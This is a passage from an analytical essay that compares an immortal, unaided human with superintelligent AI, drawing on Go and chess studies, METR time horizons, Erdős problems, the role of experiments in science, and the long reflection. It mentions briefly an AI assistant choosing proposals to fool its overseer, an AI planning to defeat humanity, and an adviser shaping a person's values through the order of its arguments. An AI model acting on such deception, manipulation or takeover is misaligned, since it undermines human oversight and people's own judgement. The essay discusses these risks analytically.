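The immortal human doesn't face this shortage in the same way, because the model assumes a fixed amount of human time and his is unlimited. If his assistant makes a proposal every second and he can check one a day, he sees only one in 86,400. But he can tell the assistant to wait, which a company with competitors can't do. In a million years he can check 365 million proposals, which is plenty if one in ten is good and the assistant hasn't chosen them to fool him.

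Catalini and colleagues point to another, more gradual problem. People become good at checking work by doing routine work themselves, so a company that automates its junior jobs may run out of experts. The immortal human could also lose his skills if he spent a thousand years only approving the assistant's work. He could take a century off to practise, but he would first have to notice that his judgement had got worse.

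## What long human effort has found and missed

Practice doesn't always make experts better. Professional Go players work at the game full time and study the games of earlier professionals, yet the quality of their moves hardly changed between 1950 and 2016. It rose soon after computer programs overtook them. We can't examine a million years of human work, but we can examine several generations of Go experts working on the same problem.

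### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. People have played it for more than 2,000 years. The rules fit on a page and anyone can count the score at the end, but the score measures only the game as a whole. Nobody has time to check even one move against every possible sequence of replies.

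In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a later program, KataGo, to grade more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo simulated 10,000 ways the game might go, then compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the best move it could find. Moves with a smaller difference scored higher on an index of decision quality. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to have learned most from the programs.

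The index was nearly flat for 66 years, which surprised the researchers, and then climbed after 2016. From then on, players also made novel moves earlier in their games, even though such moves should come later as the record of old games grows. Shin and colleagues counted move 10 as the novel one if a game's first nine moves had occurred in some earlier game but its first ten had not.

Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the index than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, scores rose by 0.60 points for familiar moves and 1.11 points for novel ones, which narrowed the gap to 0.09. Professionals before 2016 therefore had good reason not to experiment, because novel moves usually weakened their play.

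Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement, so the players seem to have learned something more general. Shin and colleagues found a similar rise in quality when they left out the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, which were about 40% of the total. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the best line, where a memorised sequence wouldn't help.

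KataGo, which rated the moves, is the same kind of program that players trained with, so some of the rise may reflect a shared style. This is probably a small problem, since programs of this kind beat every human. The timing is stronger evidence than most historical comparisons offer, though it can't rule out every other cause.

The new moves had always been legal, and professionals took only a few years to learn from them. They could recognise good play that they had failed to find. But the programs also gave them a way to check the moves. A player who wonders about a strange move today can see a program's estimate of its chance of winning. Before 2016, he had to try it in real games, where luck hides small improvements. If a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, it takes about 10,000 games, or 27 years at one game a day, for the difference to stand out clearly from luck.

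The moves in the study come from roughly 98,000 games, enough to test only about ten such moves by results alone. An immortal player who played one game a day would finish 365 million games in a million years, about 3,700 times as many. The 66 years in which human play stayed flat are therefore little evidence of what he would find. With unlimited time, he could play out every line, as he could in chess.

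### Concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal calculations for concepts that people might learn. They kept those that another AI could learn from examples, and found chess positions that illustrated each one.

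*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* (Schut and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether the chess grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave could learn from AlphaZero. Each of them tried to solve some positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions of the same kind. The paper reports that all four did better on the new positions.

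The result is evidence that humans can understand at least some of the concepts a superhuman chess program uses. The grandmasters had spent most of their lives on chess, yet they improved after a short course. With only four players, the study can't rule out that ordinary practice at this kind of puzzle explains part of the improvement. The researchers also selected concepts for being teachable, so if AlphaZero has others that no human could learn, this method would probably have excluded them.

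### Research that gets harder

Scientists and engineers keep changing the problem they work on, unlike players of board games, whose rules are fixed. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors measured how much progress a given amount of research produces by dividing the growth rate of some useful quantity by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

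Their best-known example is the computer chip. From the early 1970s, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. To keep up that pace, the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. By this measure, research productivity fell by almost 7% a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and his co-authors also found declines in farming and medicine.

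One explanation is that researchers make the easier discoveries first. Those who come later face harder problems and have to learn more before they can add to what is known. Another explanation is that people organise research badly. Rival companies repeat each other's work, scientists spend months applying for grants, and funders prefer safe projects. The similar declines in chips, crops and drugs favour the first explanation because these fields have different employers and funders, although research in all three could still be badly organised in some of the same ways.

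Whether research productivity fell also depends on how it is measured. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so doubling that number meant adding 2,300 more. After 43 years of doubling every two years, the next doubling adds about seven billion. Measured in transistors added, each researcher achieved far more in 2014 than in 1971. Productivity fell only when measured in doublings, because each one took about 14% more work than the one before.

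The immortal human can avoid most problems of organisation because he has no grants to apply for and no rivals, although he may repeat work he has forgotten. But progress would still get harder as he went on. If the chip industry had kept its 1971 workforce, the progress it made in 43 years would have taken about 250. Given a million years, nearly 4,000 times as long, the same workforce would achieve only about four times as many doublings, even if atoms were small enough to allow them.

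The chip figures support the view that unlimited time is enough, because each further doubling takes a finite amount of work. They also show that a vast but finite amount of time may add little. Both conclusions assume that the difficulty keeps rising at the same rate, but a new kind of technology could start the series again with easy discoveries.

### Ten minutes at a time

HCH builds long thought out of short pieces of work. Between 2018 and 2020, the research non-profit Ought tried something similar with real people, which it called "factored cognition".

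In relay programming experiments, each programmer worked for ten minutes on a puzzle that needed both mathematics and code, then wrote notes and left, as Turing's clerk does after each step. A stranger carried on from the notes. The relay teams did much worse than programmers who worked on such puzzles in the usual way.

When each programmer in a relay has ten minutes, a newcomer who needs five minutes to read the notes loses half of that time. If the notes grow until they take ten minutes to read, nobody can add anything, however many programmers join. A relay can avoid this only by dividing the puzzle into parts that each need short notes, and finding a good division may be as hard as solving the puzzle.

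Ought also asked people to judge claims about film reviews when each judge could see only one step of an argument. These experiments didn't settle whether such judgements can be combined reliably. The participants had little practice at working this way, and the experiments were tiny compared with the 111 million copies in the earlier HCH example.

Language models are better subjects for such experiments, because a computer can run thousands of copies that all start from the same state. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise novels by summarising short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the model's summaries as highly as the average summary written by a human. One difficulty is that a detail in chapter 2 may look trivial to anyone who hasn't read chapter 30.

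Ought had more success in 2023 with questions about scientific papers. Its researchers broke each task into steps, found the steps the model got wrong, and fixed them. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on one task, which was to describe the placebo used in a clinical trial. Both studies used models that are now old. But in the second, people who understood the task divided it into steps, which HCH would have to do for itself.

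By 2026 the pieces were longer. The agents behind OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof together did up to a century of work in less than four days. This shows that many agents together can do serious mathematics. It is weaker evidence for HCH, because these agents can work for hours and build up context, which the relay programmers couldn't do.

### Measuring AI in human time

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can do, where length is the time a human expert needs. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. When the AI succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the expert.

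Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, which takes about three seconds, the AI has to say which of four files is a certain kind of program. In one that takes eight hours, it has to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. If t is the human time for a task and h is the AI's horizon, the researchers estimate its chance of success as

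1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Researchers found that an AI's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the ratio is five, an AI with a 50% horizon of two hours has about a 12% chance of completing a task that takes a person twenty hours. If its risk of a fatal mistake were the same every hour, as in the argument about endless tasks, the chance would be only 0.1%.

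This is partly because tasks of the same length differ so much. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third. More attempts at the tasks it always failed wouldn't have helped, just as rechecking doesn't help people find errors they are unable to see.

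METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. By this standard, most of an exhaustive search also consists of short tasks. Someone who tests one molecule a day for a million years does a one-day task 365 million times. In a typical long task, by contrast, such as repairing a complicated program, each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

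### Why only successes count

METR bases the length of most tasks on how long they took the people who completed them. In the original study, experts made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286, or 51%. The 272 failed attempts didn't affect the lengths.

In episode 47 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, METR's David Rein accepts that a competent person's failure at a task suggests the task is hard. But he thinks the researchers would have needed many more attempts to make good use of the failures. They could then have borrowed methods from medicine for studies that end before some patients have recovered, because a person who gives up after six hours might have succeeded in the seventh.

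The interviewer, Daniel Filan, worries that measuring difficulty by time makes hard tasks look too much like easy ones. Multiplying 67 by 34 on paper takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation may take no longer for someone who knows how, but far fewer people do. Rein replies that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. AI systems could already answer questions most people couldn't, yet still failed at everyday jobs with many steps, and he hopes task length captures that second kind of difficulty.

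The time horizon is therefore a poor guide to insight. It measures how far an AI can get with work that some expert has already done. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, such as those where it is unclear whether the work is going well.

### A task for an immortal graduate

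An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Kwa and colleagues write that a future AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. The argument is that if METR counts only tasks that people complete, an AGI could do them all, so its chance of success would never drop to one half, however long the tasks.

This looks absurd for very long tasks. A thousand-year task is one that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years, with internet access but no help from other people or AI. An AI that could usually do such tasks would seem to be a superintelligence, and an infinite horizon would require even more capability.

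The usual reply is that the AI gets time too. If the graduate and the AI may each take a thousand years, the AI needs to be no more superintelligent than the graduate. We think this answers the charge of absurdity. It also makes an infinite horizon much less dramatic, since it would mean only that the AI keeps pace with a patient human on tasks of every length. In practice, METR limits the time and computation an AI may use in each run.

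The argument is weaker in how it treats failure. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before announcing a proof, so by METR's rule it might count as a seven-year task. But many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed, and nobody could have hired one in 1986 and expected a proof by 1993. So an AI that fails to settle a similarly hard conjecture hasn't failed at something people can reliably do in seven years.

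People probably succeed in far fewer than half of their attempts at such tasks. An AI as capable as the best humans would also fail at most of them, so its time horizon would be finite. An AGI needs an infinite horizon only if we assume that it succeeds at everything any human has ever succeeded at, which no single human does.

Unlike Wiles's predecessors, an immortal human wouldn't die before he finished. But he could still give up, make a mistake he never notices, or go on forever without thinking of the right approach. His time horizon would be infinite only if none of these failures became more likely than success as tasks grew longer.

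### The end of the ruler

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. The strongest model in the original study, OpenAI's o3, reached about 110 minutes, and horizons doubled roughly every seven months between the two. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

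The original collection had few tasks much longer than that, and none above 30 hours. If a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, nobody can tell at what task length its success rate would drop to 50%. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human time, because people have to do them first. The human attempts in the original study took 2,529 hours in total. That is enough time for only 15 attempts at a task that takes a working month, and perhaps half of those would fail.

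### Sixty-eight problems that people had left open

Open problems in mathematics avoid this limit, because nobody needs to know how long a human would take. They also record what people have failed to find so far. Of the 1,217 Erdős problems on Thomas Bloom's website, 652 were unsolved in August 2026.

A problem can stay open for fifty years even if people have spent little time on it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure. Mathematicians had forgotten them until the Erdős problems website made them better known, and the solutions were simple variations on familiar methods. People had missed these answers because the problems got little attention, and an immortal human could find many of them by working through the list.

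In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His unit distance conjecture was that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture with an 18-page argument. Mathematicians had worked on the problem intermittently for eighty years and written many papers about it, but they had missed an answer short enough for an expert to read in a day or two, though checking it properly may take longer.

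To see how often AI can do this, Bloom chose the open Erdős problems he thought were hardest and most interesting. He and the research group Epoch AI turned them into a test in which an AI must prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean. In earlier tests of this kind, an AI mostly had to produce an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with some unusual property. Most open problems instead require a proof that covers every case, and Lean can check those too. But a model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean. The Lean version of the 18-page argument is 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it relies on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

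Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from September. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, solved two, and the other four solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
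|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The last column understates what the solutions cost, because most of the money went on problems that Astra never solved. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. METR's task lengths are distorted in the same way when people fail. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's similar criticism of company announcements, that "successes are announced and failures are not."

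By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed solutions to 17 of its 68 problems, many of them from the large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Neither people nor machines had solved the other 51. Nobody knows whether those need one more good idea or another century of work, and recent forecasts have been poor. Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, but Levent Alpöge and Claude delivered one in November 2026.

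These results show at most that human mathematicians hadn't succeeded yet, after an amount of effort that nobody has measured. They don't show that humans working alone would never have succeeded. Even the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't too long for an immortal human to write. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 700 years at one page a day.

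There may also be a much shorter proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis without AI. If the draft is correct, a human found his own proof at about the same time. But within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

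## Questions that need experiments, deadlines or judgement

A patient reader can check Masullo's 940 pages for mistakes using only the pages. Nobody can check a drug that way, because its effect depends on the body of the person who takes it. Working only on paper, a superintelligence could check the drug no better than the immortal human could, unless it already knew enough about human bodies to predict the effect. That knowledge would have to come from somebody's observations.

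### Why drugs and materials need trials

Experiments are needed even when the laws of physics are known. Quantum mechanics in principle predicts how any material will behave, but the exact calculation needs a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, together have 28 electrons. If each electron's position is given by three coordinates, and each coordinate can have only ten values, there are 10^84 arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, which work well for some materials and badly for others. They find out which by making the material and measuring it.

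A person with unlimited time and paper could finish the exact calculation, but it would describe a perfect crystal. A real sample contains impurities, and he can't calculate which ones if nobody has examined it.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simpler example of missing information. Someone says they have three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence could work out the third sibling's sex from this statement. Even infinite time wouldn't help, the post says, because "you're looking for something that isn't there." Family photographs might settle it, but those would be new data.

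### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a good reasoner could learn from a little data. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 signals.

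People work out that the signals form a picture, and one of their two leading theories is that it shows objects in a world with five dimensions. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. By then they have a fairly good theory of how things move there. The senders turn out to be rather dim creatures whose computer is probably running the Earth as a simulation. The people study the senders' psychology, persuade the senders to let them onto the senders' internet, and eventually build tiny machines in the senders' world. The time from the first conversation to the machines is three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people.

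In Yudkowsky's story, humans with a vast amount of time represent a superintelligent AI, and the senders represent us. There are many of these humans, though, and they are much cleverer than average. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about a superintelligence that reasons perfectly about probabilities. If it watched a falling apple through a webcam, he says, it would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one.

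Three frames are enough to show that the apple is accelerating. Suppose they are a tenth of a second apart, and the apple has fallen 5 centimetres by the second frame and 20 by the third. It fell 5 centimetres in the first interval and 15 in the next, so it is speeding up. Two frames would show only that it had moved, and checking that the acceleration is steady would take a fourth.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replies that the frames don't show why the apple accelerates. According to Newton, all masses attract each other. But two apples falling side by side in a video don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton to anyone who doesn't know about the Earth. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but so weakly that in ten seconds each would move about a billionth of a metre. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze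 pushes an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, several billion times stronger than that attraction. The physicist Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicately hung rod and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory.

Simpler theories also fit the video. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything equally, or the scene might not be real. titotal asks readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and later reveals that both were generated by computer code that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

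This disagreement is partly about what it means to "invent" a hypothesis. A reasoner could write down general relativity without seeing an apple, since mathematicians had developed the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it. But titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations too. To identify the right theory among all those that fit, a reasoner needs observations for which the theories give different predictions, and three frames of an apple don't provide any.

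This criticism doesn't refute Yudkowsky's more general point that people use data inefficiently. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915. A better reasoner might have saved most of those 56 years, but it would still have needed the astronomers' observations.

Even if the data imply an answer, finding it takes work. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* compares this with finding the shortest route through a list of cities, where the map contains the answer but nobody can see it just by looking. It argues that every discovery takes some minimum number of steps, and that a system that seems to skip steps must have learned them earlier or had them built in.

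One commenter objects that AlphaZero needed only an afternoon to rediscover centuries of chess theory. The post's author answers a similar point about Go by saying that playing several million games is a lot of processing. Both can be right, because a fast computer can do a lot of processing in an afternoon. The author also admits that "slow" has no exact meaning in the argument.

Unlimited time would let the immortal human do any finite amount of work on his data, but it wouldn't add to the data. So a superintelligence that is allowed one more observation may learn something he never will.

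### How many trials better reasoning can save

*That Alien Message* itself accepts that a yes-or-no observation provides at most one bit of evidence on average. This sets a minimum number of trials, though that minimum is often low.

The chemist whose list of 1,000 molecules includes the drug needs about 500 tests on average if she tests them one at a time. If she instead mixes half the remaining molecules in one dish each time and sees whether the infection dies, she halves the list with each test and finishes in ten. This works only if the molecules don't interfere with one another. A test with eight distinguishable results, each equally likely, could cut the list to an eighth, so four tests would be enough. A superintelligence might be much better at designing such tests, but if it has no other information about these molecules, it can't reliably find the drug with fewer than four of them.

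Trials on patients are harder to shorten because luck affects the results. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment and a drug raises this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers need almost 400 patients in each group. A superintelligence that could predict who would recover anyway would need far fewer, and it might learn to make those predictions from existing hospital records. But if a drug does harm only after ten years, someone has to wait ten years or find an early sign of the harm. Nobody can know that the sign is reliable unless someone has already followed patients for that long.

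A human with unlimited time can run all these trials if he has a laboratory and willing patients. A superintelligence would need fewer trials, but that matters only if someone is waiting for the result.

### A year in a day

In the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, fighters train in a room where a year passes for every day outside. Gwern argues in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* that people could do surprisingly little with such a room in real life, mainly because nobody inside could leave or send a message until the year was over.

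An isolated researcher whose hard drive fails may have to wait months for another, and no outsider can point out an isolated group's mistakes. Gwern doubts that a longer stay would help, and thinks that academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years would very probably be "a sheer waste of human capital." This is a serious objection to leaving the immortal human alone with his paper, because even with unlimited time he can't correct a mistake he hasn't noticed.

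The room also can't speed up work that people have to do outside it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that if a share p of a job goes s times faster, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a drug takes four years of reasoning and six years of clinical trials. In the room, the reasoning takes four days of outside time, but the trials still take six years because the patients are outside. Here p is 0.4 and s is 365, so the project goes about 1.66 times faster. Even with instant reasoning, it would go only 1.67 times faster.

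Gwern thinks the room would be most useful in races. An investment firm might pay millions to give its analysts a year's head start on competitors, though the analysts would also age by a year.

Fast artificial minds would not necessarily be as limited as people in the room. An emulated brain can stay connected to the internet, run on ordinary power supplies and use outside resources. It doesn't age, and it can work on something else while it waits for an experiment. The room does have one advantage over a faster computer, which is that it speeds up everything inside it and not only the thinking. A material in the room could age 10,000 years in about 27 years of outside time.

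### Speed from inside and outside

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers people who live as software in a virtual world. If a faster computer speeds up the people and their world equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If it speeds up only the people, they have more time to think about each observation but wait longer for the next. Hutter expects their decisions to become better reasoned but, relative to their own sense of time, less informed. He suspects there is a limit to what more thinking can get out of the same information.

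To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, the wait for a one-day experiment would seem to last about 2,700 years.

People outside would see the virtual society speed up until they could no longer follow it. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, which might be enough to understand the society if it were only fast. Hutter thinks this could also work if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already close to it. In noughts and crosses, for example, a person can play perfectly, and two perfect players can differ only in speed. He doubts that humans are near such a limit in general, but says he can't rule it out.

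The immortal human is like one of the sped-up people if the rest of the world stands still while he thinks. He can then spend a million years on today's problem and deliver the answer today. If the world carries on as usual, he also gets a million years of new information, but his answer will come too late for today's problem.

### When "eventually" is too late

Suppose an epidemic has 1,000 cases and the number doubles every three days. After a month there are about a million. At the same rate, the number would pass eight billion on day 69, though a real epidemic slows down earlier because fewer people are left to infect. A cure that arrives after a month could save most of the population, but a year later it would be useful mainly against the next outbreak.

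The first trader to notice that a share is too cheap buys it, and the price rises. A trader who reaches the same conclusion an hour later, by the same reasoning, earns nothing. In a war, the opponent also changes the problem while the human is working on it. A perfect reply to an attack is useless if it takes a century to find, because the attacking army will no longer exist.

Some tasks have no deadline but allow only one attempt. If the four-dial lock is on a box that burns its contents after one wrong code, the immortal human cannot search through the codes. He can think for as long as he likes, but if nothing he knows favours one code over another, his chance of opening the box is 1 in 10,000. The locksmith who can feel the dials catch still opens it. Time can help the human only indirectly, for example if he can build identical locks and practise on them until he can feel the catch too.

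### What this means for catastrophic risk

Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe think a large enough lead in speed, memory and number of copies would be dangerous by itself, whether or not a superintelligence could have thoughts that no human could ever understand. Similarly, a medieval army facing cannon would be in danger even if its own engineers could have invented gunpowder given another few centuries.

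Even a small advantage in a single contest can become a large one over many. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of about 2882, with a 2016 program rated 3358. The usual rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. A player with only a 55% chance of winning each game would win about 84% of 101-game matches. Hutter likewise suggests that a tiny advantage might decide who survives among very intelligent competitors, though he calls his comparison with sprint finishes in sport weak.

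Sceptics answer that hard problems limit what anyone can gain from greater intelligence. The technology writer Ramez Naam makes this argument about AI systems that design better AI systems. If designing a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work, an AI that is twice as capable as its human designers, and can do twice their work, could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as capable as they are. That is about 70% of the AI's own level, so the process would die out rather than accelerate.

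In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern answers that the AI could copy itself, which produces another AI at 100% of its level for very little work. It could also use more computing power, whereas Naam's model keeps the amount fixed. And improvement could be dangerous even if it eventually stopped, since it could stop well above the human level.

Gwern also disputes the broader argument that AI will bring only small changes because it can solve only slightly larger problems than people can. An agent can often change a problem instead of solving it. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines painted on the floor. Small improvements may also bring large rewards, as they do for a shipping company with a profit margin of only a few per cent.

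The need for data is a better reason for doubt than complexity theory. A plan with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working, succeeds about 35% of the time if every step has to work on the first attempt. If each step has a 99% chance, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time. But a planner usually gets from 90% to 99% by testing, which takes time and may alert the people the plan is meant to defeat.

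However, an AI wouldn't have to start from three frames of video. It could read everything physicists have published, and titotal concedes that any real system would have far more information than the one with two pictures. The limits on data make a single untested plan to defeat humanity less likely to work, but they offer much less protection against an AI that can experiment openly, fail safely and try again, which is how companies normally want AI systems to do research.

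### The long reflection

Some decisions are hard even without time pressure. Suppose the immortal human has to decide what people should do with the rest of the galaxy. He can't run a trial, and he wouldn't learn which goals are worth having from any number of failed attempts.

Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend a very long time on such questions before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* on his blog Overcoming Bias, lists the suggested lengths. Toby Ord proposed centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and her colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, Wei Dai thousands or millions of years, and William MacAskill perhaps a million. Hanson also quotes MacAskill's proposal that people first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, and then build a society that reflects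 as much as possible and keeps its options open.

MacAskill hopes that if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with that much time would converge on it. He adds that they might have enhanced their own intelligence first. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that one of the main questions they would need to answer is whether to alter human nature. People who altered themselves before they began reflecting might have ruled out the best future. The main version of the thought experiment avoids this problem by forbidding the immortal human to improve his brain.

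Hanson's objection applies even to people who don't alter their brains. He argues that preventing every change except those needed for philosophical discussion would itself change a society enormously, including its values. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* also quotes his warning that such a regime might last forever. Someone replying there accepts that the long reflection sounds dystopian but considers the alternatives worse, since they include extinction and uncontrolled changes in values.

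*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that stopping physical progress might make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. That is plausible, because people correct many bad ideas after seeing them fail in practice, and people who only discussed things would have fewer such failures to learn from. But the original proposal may not require a complete halt. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has since said he didn't intend it as an exact plan.

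### How anyone would know that philosophy had succeeded

Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems that AI raises, doubts that people know how to recognise success in philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end a debate. In philosophy someone can always bring a new argument or reply to the last one, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds would settle the question.

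Dai compares this to a kind of Turing machine, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change answers it has already printed. It counts as solving a problem if it eventually prints the right answer and never changes it again. But a person watching the machine can't tell whether the current answer is the last.

The halting problem shows how someone can reach correct answers without knowing that they are correct. If the immortal human writes "never halts" for every program, and corrects this whenever he sees one halt, each answer will eventually be correct. But this method will never give him grounds to trust the answers he hasn't corrected. If philosophy is like this, he could find the correct theory of ethics and never know that it was correct.

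One commenter suggests building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and gaining confidence as they come to agree with one another and with careful human reasoning. Dai replies that all the models might fail on a whole class of problems that nobody has thought of yet. A majority vote among seven calculations has the same weakness, because it can't catch a mistake they all share. Another commenter thinks Dai expects the wrong thing from philosophy, and that its job is to ask good questions and pass the manageable parts on to the sciences. On that view, some philosophy succeeds in a recognisable way, but there is still no test for answers to the questions that nobody can pass on, such as what is worth valuing.

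The essay *thinking (ever better) will continue* argues that thinking has no natural end, so it would be very odd for history to consist of 100,000 years of working things out followed by an age of acting on the results. The question of how to think well is itself infinite, because a mind can always improve its methods further. The essay also argues that thinking is more than preparation, since much of what advanced minds would do and enjoy is thinking.

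If this is right, the immortal human shouldn't wait to finish thinking before he acts. But it doesn't follow that every question stays open. Mathematics shows no sign of running out of problems, yet some of its questions are settled, such as whether there is a largest prime. The long reflection only needs to produce answers that are good enough for the decisions people have to make, although people would still have to judge when an answer is good enough.

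### A standard that moves

The immortal human may also change his idea of a good answer. Dai describes philosophical reasoning as proposing arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both because of the arguments one has heard. A person can check an old mathematical proof against the same rules a thousand years later, but in ethics he must rely on his own judgement, which 10,000 years of argument will have altered.

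Even slow changes to a person's moral principles would add up over unlimited time. Suppose he revises 1% of them each century, with each equally likely to change. After 10,000 years, about 37% of his original principles would remain unrevised. After a million years, almost certainly none would. Each revision may have seemed like an improvement at the time, but he would have judged it by the principles that earlier revisions had left him with.

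The changes may still be good. Most people today are glad that their societies no longer accept slavery, and would call that progress rather than drift. But they are judging by present-day standards, and a society that had drifted in a terrible direction would also approve of where it had ended up.

The human could write down his original principles and consult them, as Turing's clerk consults his notes. He would still have to interpret them, and after 10,000 years he might read "fairness" quite differently. HCH avoids some of this drift, but its copies may not have enough time to see what was wrong with their first opinion. Several copies of the immortal human could instead reflect separately for 10,000 years and then compare their conclusions. If they disagreed, at least some of them would be wrong, or the question might have no single right answer. Agreement would be encouraging, but they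 might all have inherited the same prejudice from the original person.

A superintelligent adviser could save the human hundreds of years by giving him the best arguments on every side. If there is a correct moral view, the adviser might also find it long before he did. But he would have no reliable way to check its answer, and if the right answer for him depends partly on what he would endorse after reflection, the adviser can't simply replace his judgement with its own. It could also influence the result without lying, through the order in which it presented the arguments. Two copies of him who heard the same true arguments in different orders might end up with different values, and each would think the other had made a mistake.
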